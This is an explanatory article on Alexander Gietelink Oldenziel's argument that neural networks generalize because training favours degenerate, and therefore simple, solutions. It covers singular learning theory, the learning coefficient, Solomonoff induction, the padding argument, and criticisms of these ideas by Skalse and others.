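# Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel on why neural networks generalize: degeneracy, simplicity and Solomonoff induction

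## The question he addresses and the ideas behind it

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel is a theoretical researcher in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them. He has argued that neural networks generalize, or perform well on data outside their training set, because they favour simple solutions and simple solutions work well in the real world. He has made this case in fragments, some of them in comments under other people's posts. His profile on LessWrong, an online forum where much alignment research first appears, refers readers to two "shortform" threads, running collections of brief notes, for most of his writing. He also co-wrote a longer post, "Towards Developmental Interpretability" (July 2023), which proposes studying how structure forms inside a network during training. Another of his posts, *Announcing Timaeus* (October 2023),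 introduces a research organization that works on singular learning theory and developmental interpretability. The bibliography entry *Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel* lists only two papers: one from the NeurIPS 2024 conference, on how transformers (the architecture behind large language models) represent belief states, and one from February 2025, on how data shapes a model's structure and generalization.

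### More weights than data

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training usually uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a measure of error, on batches of data. When the weights far outnumber the data points, the data cannot determine what the weights should be.

Furman (2026), in *Deep learning as program synthesis*, uses the example of addition on a clock face with 113 hours, which shows how bad the problem is. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers to add. Suppose the training set covers 30% of them, about 3,831 pairs. Each of the other 8,938 pairs could have any of 113 answers. The number of complete answer tables that agree with all the training data is therefore 113^8,938, which has more than 18,000 digits, and exactly one of those tables is addition.

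A small transformer on this task first memorizes the training pairs and does no better than chance on the rest. If training continues, its accuracy on the unseen pairs jumps to nearly perfect within a few thousand steps. By then its weights carry out a trigonometric method that represents each number as a position on a circle and adds the angles. Researchers call the delayed jump "grokking". Fit to the training data cannot explain the jump, since the memorized solution already fit that data. Furman names weight decay, a penalty on large weights, as a driver in this case, but he considers it unclear how far that explanation extends beyond the toy setting.

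Large networks can memorize too. Louis (2025), in *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs*, recalls an experiment that Zhang and colleagues published in 2017. They replaced the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled photographs, with random ones and found that networks still reached zero error on the training set. Random labels contain no rule to find, so those networks can only have stored the answers. Yet networks of this kind do well on new photographs when they are trained on the true labels, which raises the question of why they don't just memorize those labels too.

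Gietelink Oldenziel's shortest answer to why neural networks generalize is in *All of Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's Comments + Replies*. He was responding to *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (Gillen, 2023), which proposes a way to limit how hard an AI system optimizes and relies on mathematical bounds on generalization. He wrote that classical learning theory "is flawed and predicts that neural networks should overfit when they ...", and that the correct way to understand this is through singular learning theory (SLT), Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning for models with degenerate parameters.

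That is a little too quick, because "classical learning theory" covers at least two bodies of results. The theory of Vapnik and Chervonenkis limits the gap between training error and test error by the richness of the whole set of functions a learner could produce. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / n),

where n is the number of training examples, C is a constant, and d is the largest number of points that the functions can label in every possible way. If a network can fit any labels whatever on its n training points, then d is at least n, the square root is at least 1, and the limit is useless, since an error rate cannot exceed 1 anyway. Strictly, this is a failure to rule out overfitting and not a prediction of it. Some later bounds are less empty: Gillen cites one that caps the error of a classifier of handwritten digits at about 16%, where the true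 error is an estimated 1.8%. As a description of what people in the field expected, though, the remark is fair. Furman recalls that "deep learning will just overfit" was a standard objection until recently.

The remark is better justified as a criticism of classical statistics, whose theorems about large samples assume that different parameter settings give different models. Neural networks break that assumption. In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), the mathematician Daniel Murfet gives scaling symmetry as the obvious example. In many networks, one can double the weights going into a unit and halve the weights coming out without changing the network's output. Degeneracy is the property that weights can change in some directions with little or no change in the function. Murfet argues that it matters because different regions of weight space are degenerate in different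 ways, depending on how they model the data. He concedes that it would be a dull technicality if it consisted only of such symmetries. Because of degeneracy, counting the weights overstates how complex the model is, so SLT uses the learning coefficient instead.

### Inductive bias

Degeneracy is a property of the parameter-function map, which takes a setting of the weights to the function the network computes with them. *Bias towards simple functions application to alignment*, a LessWrong post on the same puzzle, writes this as a map M from the parameter space Θ to the functions from inputs X to outputs Y. A great many points of Θ fit any given training set, but the functions they produce can disagree on any input outside it. A learner's inductive bias is its preference among functions that fit the training data equally well, and it determines which of them the learner ends up with.

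Such a preference can have several sources. The map may give some functions far more of the weight space than others, so weights picked at random among those that fit would usually yield one of the favoured functions. The route SGD takes may also matter, and designers build in preferences by hand. A University of Oxford commentary on work by Louis's group mentions convolutional networks, whose layout reflects symmetries in images. It also acknowledges that a general preference for simplicity is too broad to explain why one architecture beats another on particular data.

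Every learner needs some bias. In the addition task, suppose the true table is equally likely to be any of the 113^8,938 that agree with the training data. Whatever answer a learner gives for an unseen pair, exactly one in 113 of these tables agrees with it. Every learner therefore averages one correct answer in 113 on the unseen pairs, so a learner that gets addition perfectly right must score below that average on some other tables. This is a simple case of the "no free lunch" result. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) states the general lesson that every learning algorithm comes with restrictive assumptions that make it succeed in some circumstances and fail in others.

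Gietelink Oldenziel takes this point as his premise. In a reply under Furman's post, he writes that learning is "'mostly' about having the right inductive bias". It follows that studying networks alone can't explain why they generalize. An explanation also has to include a fact about the world, that the bias suits the problems people actually set. The averaging argument doesn't rule this out, because the average gives every table equal weight, and nearly all tables are patternless.

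### Simplicity as program length

"Patternless" can be defined exactly using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object on a chosen reference machine (a universal computer or programming language). An answer table for the clock-face task takes about 87,000 bits to write out. The addition table's complexity is far smaller, because one line of code generates it. Such compressible objects are rare. There are 2^n strings of n bits but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs more than 10 bits shorter than that, so fewer than one string in 1,024 can be compressed by more than 10 bits. Changing the reference machine shifts every complexity by at most a constant, but the constant may be large, which is a problem when asking whether the world is simple.

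Ray Solomonoff turned this measure into a method of prediction in 1964. Solomonoff induction is Bayesian prediction over all programs, with each program of length k bits weighted by 2^-k. The weight is less arbitrary than it looks, since 2^-k is the chance that k tosses of a fair coin spell out that exact program. The method therefore amounts to supposing that someone fed random bits to a universal computer and that the data are what came out. To predict, one discards every program whose output contradicts the data so far and lets the survivors vote on the next symbol according to their weights. (Programs that give probabilities instead of definite outputs gain or lose weight by Bayes' rule.)

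Suppose that only two programs reproduce the data exactly, one 10 bits long and the other 20. Their weights are 2^-10 and 2^-20, so the shorter program has 1,024 times the weight of the longer. If the short program outputs 1 next and the long one outputs 0, the prediction is 1 with probability 1,024/1,025, or 99.9%. It would take 1,024 different 20-bit programs, all making the same prediction, to match the weight of the short one. Many long programs can therefore count as much as a short one, as Lang stresses in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*. His post grew out of a question from Gietelink Oldenziel about whether the functions that networks learn are simple.

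If the long program in the example is the true one, Solomonoff induction has a total logarithmic loss of exactly 20 bits, the length of that program. Logarithmic loss is the usual score for a predictor, which loses −log2 p bits when it gave probability p to the symbol that appears. Solomonoff induction loses about 10 bits on the data before the two programs disagree, because the two programs that still fit the data began with a combined weight only slightly above 2^-10. It loses another log2 1,025 bits, again about 10, when the 0 appears. The 0 rules out the short program, and Solomonoff induction loses nothing after that.

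The general guarantee has the same form. Suppose the mixture gives weight w to a computable predictor that assigns probability μ(x) to a data sequence x. The mixture's probability for x is a sum of non-negative terms, one of which is w · μ(x), so it is at least w · μ(x). Taking negative logarithms shows that the mixture's total loss on x exceeds the predictor's by at most −log2 w bits. If w is 2^-K, where K is the predictor's complexity, the excess is at most K bits, however long the sequence is.

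Furman warns against a circular version of this result, which assumes that the data come from a simple source and then proves that a preference for simple sources works. The bound above assumes nothing about the source. It only limits how far Solomonoff induction can fall behind other predictors, so it doesn't guarantee good predictions. Every predictor, including Solomonoff induction, does badly on coin tosses, and a predictor whose shortest description is a billion bits long may stay up to a billion bits ahead of Solomonoff induction.

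Sterkenburg doubts that the result supports Occam's razor, the maxim that one should prefer simpler explanations, because the proof needs only that every candidate has some weight above zero. Program length affects only the size of the constant, and the same mixtures have other mathematical descriptions in which length does not appear explicitly. The objection is good and bears directly on Gietelink Oldenziel's view. Solomonoff's theorem shows that a bias towards short programs is safe in the long run, but not that short programs describe the world. A network with limited data needs something closer to the second claim to be true.

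Solomonoff's method also cannot be computed. Sterkenburg gives a proof that goes back to an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence that it predicts badly by calculating its probabilities for the next bit at each step and writing down a bit to which it gave one half or less. This procedure is a program, so the sequence is computable, and a second predictor that runs the program has no loss. The original predictor loses at least one bit at every step, forever, so no computable predictor can have Solomonoff's guarantee. One can approximate the ideal predictions by running more programs for longer, but a longer calculation is not necessarily more accurate at any particular stage, and Furman notes that even the known approximations are exponentially slow.

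### The argument in three steps

Lang sees an analogy between this ideal and a real network. Random weights in an architecture give a random function, just as random bits fed to a universal computer give a random program. If training works roughly like Bayesian updating, and if the likely functions are the ones with short descriptions, networks would share some of Solomonoff induction's virtues with a practical amount of computation.

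Gietelink Oldenziel makes a claim of this kind in his reply under Furman's post. It requires that the world has a specific inductive bias and that neural networks have the same one, which he calls a simplicity bias. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues used experiments to reach a similar explanation, which combines structured data with a bias towards simple functions. Gietelink Oldenziel adds, in one sentence, a reason why networks have this bias, which is that they "have a bias towards degeneracy", and degeneracy and simplicity are closely connected. (He wrote "simplicity and bias", where he evidently meant "degeneracy and simplicity".)

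1. Neural networks favour degeneracy. Among the weight settings that fit the data, learning tends to end at those where many directions of change leave the function almost as it was. The talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* likewise traces generalization to degeneracy.
2. Degeneracy amounts to simplicity. A function that very many weight settings compute is one with a short program, and the link is the padding argument: a short program in a fixed memory leaves unused space that can hold anything, so it has many equivalent copies.
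3. The world favours simplicity. The regularities behind real data have short descriptions, at least on a reasonable reference machine. He finds this hard to explain without anthropics, reasoning that starts from the fact that observers exist to ask the question.

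## How degeneracy is measured and why learning favours it

A dead neuron is a unit that outputs zero on every input. Its outgoing weights only ever multiply zero, so they can take any value without changing what the network computes. This is one of the simplest examples of degeneracy. Similarly, if a unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value.

The classical tool for finding such directions is the Fisher information matrix, which Gietelink Oldenziel's slides *Singular Information Geometry* (2021) introduce. It measures how strongly a model's predictions respond to a small change of the weights in each direction. If the predictions don't respond in some direction, the matrix has no inverse. Mathematicians call such a matrix singular, which is where singular learning theory gets its name. Furman notes that a model can have degeneracies whatever the data. Whether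 they matter in a given case depends on the data, because a dead neuron is harmless only if the network can fit the data without it.

The matrix shows that a direction is flat at a point, but not how flat. The learning coefficient λ fills that gap.

### Counting the good weights

Take the best weights in some region, and call the amount by which any other setting's loss exceeds theirs its excess loss. Then ask what share of the weights has an excess loss below ε, for smaller and smaller ε. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, state the theorem on which Watanabe built his theory. If the loss is a smooth enough function of the weights, the share shrinks like

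c · ε^λ · (ln(1/ε))^(m−1),

where c is a constant and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number. The power of ε does most of the work, since the logarithm changes slowly.

With a single weight w between −1 and 1 and an excess loss of w², the good weights are those within ε^(1/2) of zero. They make up a share ε^(1/2) of the range, so λ = 1/2. If the excess loss is w⁴, the valley has a flatter bottom and the good weights are those within ε^(1/4) of zero, so λ = 1/4.

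An ordinary minimum in two weights has excess loss w₁² + w₂². The good weights fill a disc of radius √ε, whose area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. The minimum is more degenerate when the two weights are the incoming weight w₁ and outgoing weight w₂ of a unit that the network doesn't need. When both are small, the unit adds roughly w₁w₂ times its input to the output. It should add nothing, so the squared error is roughly proportional to w₁²w₂². The good weights form a cross along the two axes, and their share is √ε · (1 + ½ ln(1/ε)), which gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

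| Excess loss | Share of weights below ε = 10⁻⁴ | Share below ε = 10⁻⁸ | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1% | 0.01% | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | 10% | 1% | 1/4 |
| w₁² + w₂² | 0.008% | 0.0000008% | 1 |
| w₁²w₂² | 5.6% | 0.1% | 1/2 |

λ is also about the number of extra bits needed to go from weights good to within ε to weights good to within ε/2, because halving ε shrinks the share of weights that qualify by a factor of about 2^λ. In a model with d weights and no degeneracy, λ is d/2, or half a bit per weight, and degeneracy lowers it.

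### What a Bayesian learner prefers

A Bayesian learner begins with probability spread over all the weights. It then multiplies the probability of each setting by e^(−nL), where n is the number of data points and L is the setting's average loss on them. (Loss here means logarithmic loss, with natural logarithms instead of base 2.) Within any region, settings whose excess loss is well above 1/n lose nearly everything. The survivors make up a share of about (1/n)^λ, and each keeps a factor of about e^(−nL), where L is now the loss at the bottom of the region. The region's total is therefore about e^(−nL) · n^(−λ). Minus the logarithm of this total is the region's free energy, and Watanabe proved that to leading order it is

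F ≈ nL + λ ln n.

The region with the lowest free energy gets the most probability. The free energy's inaccuracy penalty, nL, grows in proportion to the amount of data, far faster than its complexity penalty, λ ln n.

Suppose solution A has loss 0.010 and λ = 50, while solution B is less accurate but more degenerate, with loss 0.012 and λ = 20. After 10,000 data points, A's free energy is 100 + 461 = 561 and B's is 120 + 184 = 304, so the learner puts almost all its probability on B. After a million, A's free energy is 10,691 and B's is 12,276, so the learner favours A. The two free energies are equal when 0.002n = 30 ln n, at about 182,000 data points. The switch is abrupt, as another 5,000 points make A nearly 10,000 times as probable as B.

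So a preference for degeneracy can give way once there are enough data to justify a more accurate solution, but between equally accurate solutions it grows stronger with more data. If A and B had the same loss, the odds in favour of B would be about n^30 to 1 after n data points, or 10^120 to 1 after 10,000. In this sense, the first step of Gietelink Oldenziel's argument, that learning favours degeneracy, is a theorem about Bayesian learners. How closely SGD resembles Bayesian learning is a separate question.

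Classical statistics has a similar formula, the Bayesian information criterion, with d/2 in place of λ. For a network with a million weights, its complexity term is 500,000 ln n for every solution, so unlike a term based on λ, it can't favour one solution over another within the same network.

The learning coefficient λ also affects prediction. Free energy equals the total loss from predicting the n data points one after another, so the expected loss on the next point is the increase in free energy, L + λ(ln(n + 1) − ln n), or about L + λ/n. The λ/n term is the expected generalization error, the extra loss from having seen only n examples. At 10,000 points, the expected loss is 0.012 + 0.002 = 0.014 for B and 0.010 + 0.005 = 0.015 for A, so B, the cruder solution, also predicts better.

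However, the solution a Bayesian learner favours isn't always the better predictor. By these formulas, A starts to predict better than B at 15,000 data points, but the learner favours B until 182,000 because free energy still includes A's heavy early losses.

All these formulas become exact only as the data grow without limit. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* objects that in systems with very many weights the errors with finite data can be huge, possibly exponential in something like the number of weights. It also objects that the theory requires the degeneracy to be exact. In an invented example, an excess loss of w⁴ + 0.000001w² has λ = 1/2, because the w² term is larger for small enough w. But w⁴ dominates until ε falls to about 10⁻¹², so a learner with far fewer than a trillion data points would behave as though λ were 1/4.

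### Estimating λ in trained networks

Nobody knows the true λ of a large language model, so researchers estimate it around the weights that training has reached. This local learning coefficient, introduced by Lau and colleagues in 2024, comes from a random walk. The walk starts at the trained weights w* and takes small noisy steps that drift towards low loss, while a spring-like penalty keeps it near w*. The estimate is

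λ̂ = nβ · (average loss along the walk − loss at w*),

where β sets how strongly the loss restrains the noise. If many directions are degenerate, the walk can wander without much rise in loss, and the estimate is low. The two one-weight cases show why the formula works. With excess loss w², and ignoring the spring, the walk visits each w with a probability proportional to e^(−nβw²). The average of w² is then 1/(2nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1/2. The same calculation for w⁴ gives 1/4.

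Estimates for large models can't be compared with a known answer, so Urdshals and colleagues used compression as an independent check. A computer stores weights on a grid, and rounding does little harm if a grid cell fits inside the region of low excess loss. Comparing the volume of a cell with the volume of that region suggests that each weight needs about (λ/d) · log2(1/ε) bits. At ε = 1/1,024, a network without degeneracy would need five bits per weight, and a network whose λ is a tenth of d would need one. The argument is informal, because a cell can have a small enough volume and still stick out of the region.

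They tested this on Pythia, a family of language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. They rounded every weight to a grid with a limited number of evenly spaced values and found how coarse the grid could be for each checkpoint before the loss rose by 0.5. Checkpoints with a higher estimated λ needed finer grids. For models of up to 6.9 billion weights, a straight line fitted the relation with an R² of 0.98 (1 is a perfect fit) over a large range of checkpoints, with those outside the range excluded.

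That is good evidence that the estimates measure something real about large networks, but it is a weaker test of the volume law. The law concerns very small ε, and a rise of 0.5 in the loss means that the compressed model typically gives the correct next token about 40% less probability than before. The paper also describes the straight line inconsistently. In one place it is a relation between λ and the number of bits, as the formula predicts, and in another it is a relation between λ and the number of grid intervals, whose logarithm is the number of bits. Urdshals and colleagues caution that the estimates are sensitive to the settings of the walk and probably differ from the true values.

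In their results, the estimated λ rose during training, so the models became less degenerate as they learned. That fits the trade-off in the free energy, if more training acts like more data. The claim that networks favour degeneracy can then hold only as a comparison between solutions of similar accuracy.

Carroll describes a 2024 paper in which Hoogland and colleagues studied in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt. They found that this ability emerges in distinct stages, and that probing the geometry of the loss around the current weights reveals those stages.

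### Skalse's criticism

None of this shows that degenerate solutions are simple, and Joar Skalse argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) that the mathematics of SLT cannot show it. He accepts Watanabe's theorems but denies that they explain why networks generalize. The theorems hold for any model that meets their conditions, including models that generalize badly from small samples. Showing that low λ implies simple functions requires facts about the particular parameter-function map.

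He also calls the generalization result a "Bayesian sleight of hand", because it guarantees good performance relative to the learner's built-in prior, which may not suit real problems. This slightly understates the theorem, since the λ/n formula holds for each true distribution separately, not just on average over the prior. But λ depends on both the true distribution and the model, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that it is small for the problems people care about.

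Skalse illustrates the gap with a learner that has 15 weights and fits polynomials of degree four. The constant term is a single weight, the coefficient of x is a product of two weights, and so on up to five for x⁴. He argues that, given the single data point (1, 1), the learner will favour x⁴ over simpler curves through the point, because the weights can vary in more directions around x⁴ without changing the function.

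In the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, one reader objected that the constant solution has the lowest λ by far, since any of the other 14 weights can vary. The reader was right to doubt the example, but the constant and x⁴ solutions tie on λ. If the loss is squared error over a spread of values of x, each of the five coefficients adds 1/2 to λ, whether its correct value is zero or not, so every polynomial in the model has λ = 5/2. The logarithmic factor, which depends on m, then determines which solution has the larger volume. A coefficient that should be zero raises m by one less than the number of weights in its product, so m is 11 for the constant and 7 for x⁴. The constant therefore has the larger volume, and the example fails.

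His general point still holds, because other maps have the property he wanted. For example, suppose a learner with one weight w computes (1 + w³)x². At w = 0 it computes x², and the excess loss around that point grows like w⁶, so λ = 1/6. At w = −1 it computes the constant zero, and the minimum there is an ordinary one with λ = 1/2. Degeneracy therefore biases this learner towards x², the more complicated function.

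Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, rejected Skalse's charge that SLT "abstracts away from" the prior and the parameter-function map, because λ depends on both. It does, but this doesn't answer the criticism, since the theorems take λ as given by the map and don't predict which functions will have a low λ. Foré himself suggested that deep learning researchers want something other than what SLT currently provides.

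Murfet thinks SLT comes close to resolving how a model with more weights than data can generalize at all, but he called the existing results "far from resolving" why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. In his view, SLT reduces this second problem to explaining why networks reach low loss and low λ on such data, along with a related quantity that measures fluctuations. He had met people who believed that SLT had already solved the problem, and he thought Skalse's complaint about how proponents present SLT was fair. Gietelink Oldenziel's remark that SLT is the correct way to understand why networks don't overfit is defensible as an account of how generalization is possible, but it claims more than Murfet does if it is meant to explain why actual networks generalize.

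Murfet also warned against treating the learning coefficient λ as a stand-in for Kolmogorov complexity. λ measures how much more information it takes to refine nearly correct weights within one model, whereas program length involves no such model. He believes the two are related but different.

The disagreement about real networks is narrower. Liam Carroll, who had written one of the posts that Skalse criticized, called the polynomial example "quite pathological" and expected λ and Kolmogorov complexity to be reasonably well correlated in practice. Skalse agreed with both points and wrote that low λ "almost certainly is correlated with simplicity" in neural networks. But he objected that the correlation does not follow from SLT and requires an extra assumption about networks.

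Other commenters offered reasons to believe the assumption. One considered a network with a single input whose output is a line with kinks. If two neighbouring pieces of the line have the same slope, the kink between them disappears, and this hidden kink can move along the straight stretch without changing the function. Functions with fewer visible kinks leave more hidden ones free to move, so simpler functions have more degeneracy. The commenter argued that the polynomial learner lacks this effect because its symmetries are the same everywhere.

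Another commenter imagined data produced by a network three units wide and a learner four units wide. The learner's spare unit gives it the kind of freedom that lowers λ. If the data came from a network four units wide, the learner would need every unit and would lose that freedom. Skalse asked whether this just assumes that a network's bias matches what people expect of the world. The commenter replied that it makes an assumption about the world itself, which is that smaller networks better match whatever process produces the data.

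## From degeneracy to short programs: the padding argument

If a neural network has a spare unit, many of that unit's weights can take any value, just as a computer's spare memory can hold anything. This similarity connects degeneracy with program length. According to *The Coding Theorem*, a LessWrong post that proves the underlying result, Gietelink Oldenziel named the connection the padding argument after Matthias Dellago and Lucius Bushnaq had independently rediscovered it. He asserts the connection in his reply under Furman's post but doesn't work it out, so the steps have to be filled in from other people's work.

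### Copies in a fixed memory

Suppose a computer has 100 bits of memory, reads its program from the left, and stops reading when the program ends. A 20-bit program leaves 80 bits unread, and those can hold anything, so 2^80 memory contents run the same program. A 60-bit program leaves 40 bits unread, so 2^40 memory contents run it. If someone fills the memory by tossing a coin 100 times, the shorter program is 2^40 (about a trillion) times as likely to turn up as the longer one. The 20-bit program's share of all possible memory contents is 2^80/2^100 = 2^-20, which is the weight Solomonoff induction gives it. Choosing the memory contents uniformly at random therefore favors short programs without any added preference for them.

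The computer must be able to detect where a program ends. It can do this if the set of programs is prefix-free, meaning that no program is the beginning of another. The codes 0, 10, 110 and 111 are prefix-free, but 0, 01 and 10 are not, because a computer that has read a 0 can't determine whether the program is over. Without this property, the match between copies and program length holds only up to a logarithmic error.

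*Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?* raises the worry that Solomonoff's formula counts simplicity twice, once through the weight 2^-k and once through the number of copies. Its example is a program of 1,000 bits, to which one can add 1,000 bits of dead code (text inside the program that never runs) in 2^1000 ways. Each padded version is more than 2,000 bits long, so its weight is correspondingly tiny. If marking off the dead code takes 10 bits, all 2^1000 versions together add only about a thousandth to the weight of the original. One reply pointed out that the same dead code also fits into longer programs, so the comparison between programs hardly changes.

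The discussion did establish that if programs have a maximum length, one can give them all equal weight and still get nearly Solomonoff's predictions. Another reply argued that some exponential penalty on length is unavoidable, because the number of programs grows exponentially with length and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. That is true only on average, since one could still give half the probability to a single program a billion bits long.

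Padding also changes the odds in the clock-face addition task. Suppose the memory holds 100,000 bits and a program for addition takes 1,000, which gives it 2^99,000 copies. A written-out answer table takes 87,000 bits, leaving 13,000 free, so each table has 2^13,000 copies. About 2^61,000 tables agree with the training data, and together they have about 2^74,000 copies. The addition program is therefore about 2^25,000 times as likely as all those tables combined.

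Addition's serious rivals are short programs that add correctly with a few exceptions. Specifying one unseen pair and a wrong answer for it takes about 20 bits, so there are about 2^20 such exceptions. If handling an exception took no extra code, the programs with one exception would together have the same share as addition. If it takes 10 more bits, their combined share is about a thousandth of addition's, and each is wrong on only one pair.

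### The converse

So far the argument runs from short programs to many copies. Gietelink Oldenziel also needs the converse, because a learner that favours degenerate solutions might otherwise favour complicated ones that happen to have a great many long programs. For a universal computer, Leonid Levin proved the converse in 1974. Let P(x) be the probability that random bits make the reference machine print the string x, and let K(x) be the string's Kolmogorov complexity. There is a constant c such that, for every x,

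2^-K(x) ≤ P(x) ≤ c · 2^-K(x).

The padding argument gives the left-hand inequality, since the shortest program alone contributes 2^-K(x) to the probability. The right-hand inequality is harder to prove, because it requires finding a short program for any string that has many long ones.

*The Coding Theorem* does this by running all programs in parallel, one step at a time, and keeping a running total for each string of the weights of the programs that have printed it. Each time a string's total first passes a power of one half, such as 1/8 or 1/4, the procedure assigns the string a new codeword of roughly matching length. The codewords don't run out because the weights of all programs add up to at most 1. A codeword can be decoded by rerunning the procedure until it assigns that codeword to a string, so the codeword and the procedure together form a program for the string. If P(x) is 2^-30,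 x has a program of 30 bits plus a constant.

Nate Soares had similarly argued in *K-complexity is silly; use cross-entropy instead* that having many codes is another way of being simple. By Levin's theorem, counting codes and measuring the shortest one give the same answer for strings, up to a constant, but they can differ for other objects. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* warns that degeneracy and description length are not equivalent for the probabilistic laws over which Solomonoff induction averages. Running a program shows which string it prints, but no finite run can confirm that two programs agree on infinitely many inputs. Levin's theorem still applies to a network with inputs of fixed size and limited precision, because its table of answers is finite.

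### From memory to weights

In a network, the fraction of weight space that computes a function plays the role of the number of copies. A region with learning coefficient λ fills a fraction of roughly ε^λ, so it takes about λ · log2(1/ε) bits to specify. With λ = 20 and ε = 2^-10, that is 200 bits. Random weights land in the region with probability about 2^-200, the same as the chance that random memory contains a particular 200-bit program. A solution with λ = 30 would take 300 bits and be 2^100 times less likely.

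The analogy is loose in one respect. The number of bits a solution takes depends on the error tolerance ε (the first solution takes 400 bits at ε = 2^-20), whereas a program's length doesn't. In an early sketch, Bushnaq proposed a conversion factor equal to the numerical precision of the weights. He has since replaced that sketch, which he says contains many mistakes.

A larger gap is that any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including the polynomials in Skalse's criticism, has regions of small and large volume. Volume is related to program length only if the network can act as a computer, with its weights as the program. *Deep learning is cheap Solomonoff induction*, a discussion of a talk by Bushnaq, covers a version of the argument that rests on such assumptions. Bushnaq said the talk involved "a lot of hand waving".

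To run programs, a network needs a way to repeat steps, which a single pass through a fixed stack of layers doesn't provide. Bushnaq therefore had in mind recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly, and transformers that read their own earlier output. For a network without such loops, he expected λ to be closer to circuit complexity, the size of the smallest circuit of logic gates that computes a function. A short program can repeat a step a million times, but a circuit that computes the same function may have to be enormous. One participant in the discussion thought it plausible that a preference for small circuits is more correct than a preference for short programs.

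Even with loops, the count carries over exactly only if each bit of the program shrinks the volume by no more than a factor of about two, and the weights that the program doesn't use are harmless at any value.

### Bushnaq's bound

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, takes a more careful approach, starting with a learner that predicts yes-or-no labels for a series of inputs and gives equal weight to all programs of some fixed length. Because of padding, Solomonoff induction's guarantee carries over to any program that fits within this length. He then limits the programs' running time and memory, which makes the method computable. The learner's total loss is now at most the loss of any program that runs within the limits, plus that program's length. On a different reference machine, the bound grows by a constant and the programs may need somewhat more time and memory.

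For networks, Bushnaq replaces programs with weights. A Bayesian learner begins with equal probability over a large box of weight settings. Choose any setting w* in the box and any tolerance ε. Some share of the box makes nearly the same predictions as w*, in the sense that the base-2 logarithm of the probability of each label, on every possible input, differs by at most ε. Let C be minus the base-2 logarithm of that share. Then, over N labels,

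total loss of the learner ≤ total loss of w* + C + Nε.

The proof is the same as for Solomonoff induction, except that volume replaces a program's weight. The settings that match w* make up a share 2^-C of the volume, and each gives all N labels together at least 2^-(Nε) times the probability that w* does. The learner therefore gives the labels at least 2^-(C + Nε) times the probability that w* does.

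Suppose that C = 20 · log2(1/ε) for some good w*. With 10,000 labels and ε = 2^-10, the excess loss is at most 200 + 10 = 210 bits, or about 0.02 bits per label, compared with one bit per label for guessing by coin toss. With a million labels, the same ε raises the limit to 1,177 bits, but ε = 2^-16 lowers it to 335. More data therefore justify a more exact description of w*. Bushnaq leaves open whether C follows a formula like this in real networks, and whether the random walks that estimate λ could also estimate C.

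The main theorems of SLT assume that every example is drawn independently from the same distribution. They therefore offer little help if a classifier trains on photographs of animals outdoors and then has to recognize animals indoors. Bushnaq's proof makes no assumption about where the inputs come from, because the matching weights agree with w* on every input. SLT requires only average agreement on the training distribution. Fewer weights meet Bushnaq's stricter condition, so C is larger than the corresponding quantity in SLT. (Bushnaq instead writes that C would presumably tend to be smaller.) One can reduce C by ruling out inputs that will never occur, such as images above a certain brightness.

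This guarantee is useful only if w* itself predicts well indoors, and it limits the total loss but not when the loss occurs. In the earlier example of a 10-bit and a 20-bit program, Solomonoff induction lost about 10 bits when the two programs first disagreed. The same can happen when the photographs change from outdoor to indoor. By then, the learner may have put nearly all its probability on weights that recognize animals partly by the grass around them. It recovers only because it keeps learning from indoor labels, which a network with frozen weights cannot do.

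The bound also does not show whether C is small for functions with short programs. Bushnaq turns this question into two conjectures that networks and bounded computers can replace each other as learners with a fixed overhead.

He thinks something like the first is true, namely that a computer with enough time and memory can do nearly as well as any network. It can simulate the network and use random bits as the weights. If describing the architecture takes a bits, a function with a 2^-200 share of the weights has a share of at least about 2^-(200 + a) of the computer's memory contents. By Levin's theorem, the function then has a program of about 200 + a bits, plus a constant. This supports the claim that very degenerate functions are simple. But the argument would also hold for a network with no simplicity bias at all, such as one that could compute 2^n functions and gave them all equal shares,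 so that each took n bits to specify.

Explaining generalization also requires the second conjecture, that functions with short programs get large shares of the weights. Bushnaq expects it to be false for networks in general, because his definition of a network is broad enough to include polynomials. He had hoped to prove it for any architecture that can simulate a bounded computer, such as a transformer that writes out intermediate steps, but found this harder than he expected.

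Padding is harder in a network because, while a computer doesn't read its spare memory, a network computes with all its weights, and the unused ones can disturb the result unless it is built to work whatever their values. In Gietelink Oldenziel's attempts so far, each bit of program lowers the guaranteed volume by more than one bit. If the loss were two bits, a 20-bit program would be guaranteed a share of only 2^-40 instead of 2^-20. The inequality is trivial for a computer, but nobody has yet established it for transformers, and his second step depends on it.

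*Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) also connects neural networks to program length, but through the weight norm, a measure of the overall size of the weights. The result covers looped networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly, with weights of fixed precision. The smallest norm among such networks that print a given string equals the string's Kolmogorov complexity, up to a logarithmic factor. At fixed precision, every norm equals the number of nonzero weights, up to a constant factor. Weight decay therefore produces a preference that matches Solomonoff's up to a polynomial factor.

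This avoids the problem of unused weights, because the penalty favours setting them to zero, where they do no harm. It is good evidence that a network's weights can encode programs compactly. But the preference for simplicity here comes from a penalty the designer adds, not from the number of weight settings that compute the same function. The result therefore supports Gietelink Oldenziel's conclusion about simplicity more than his explanation of it.

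### Short programs and robust programs

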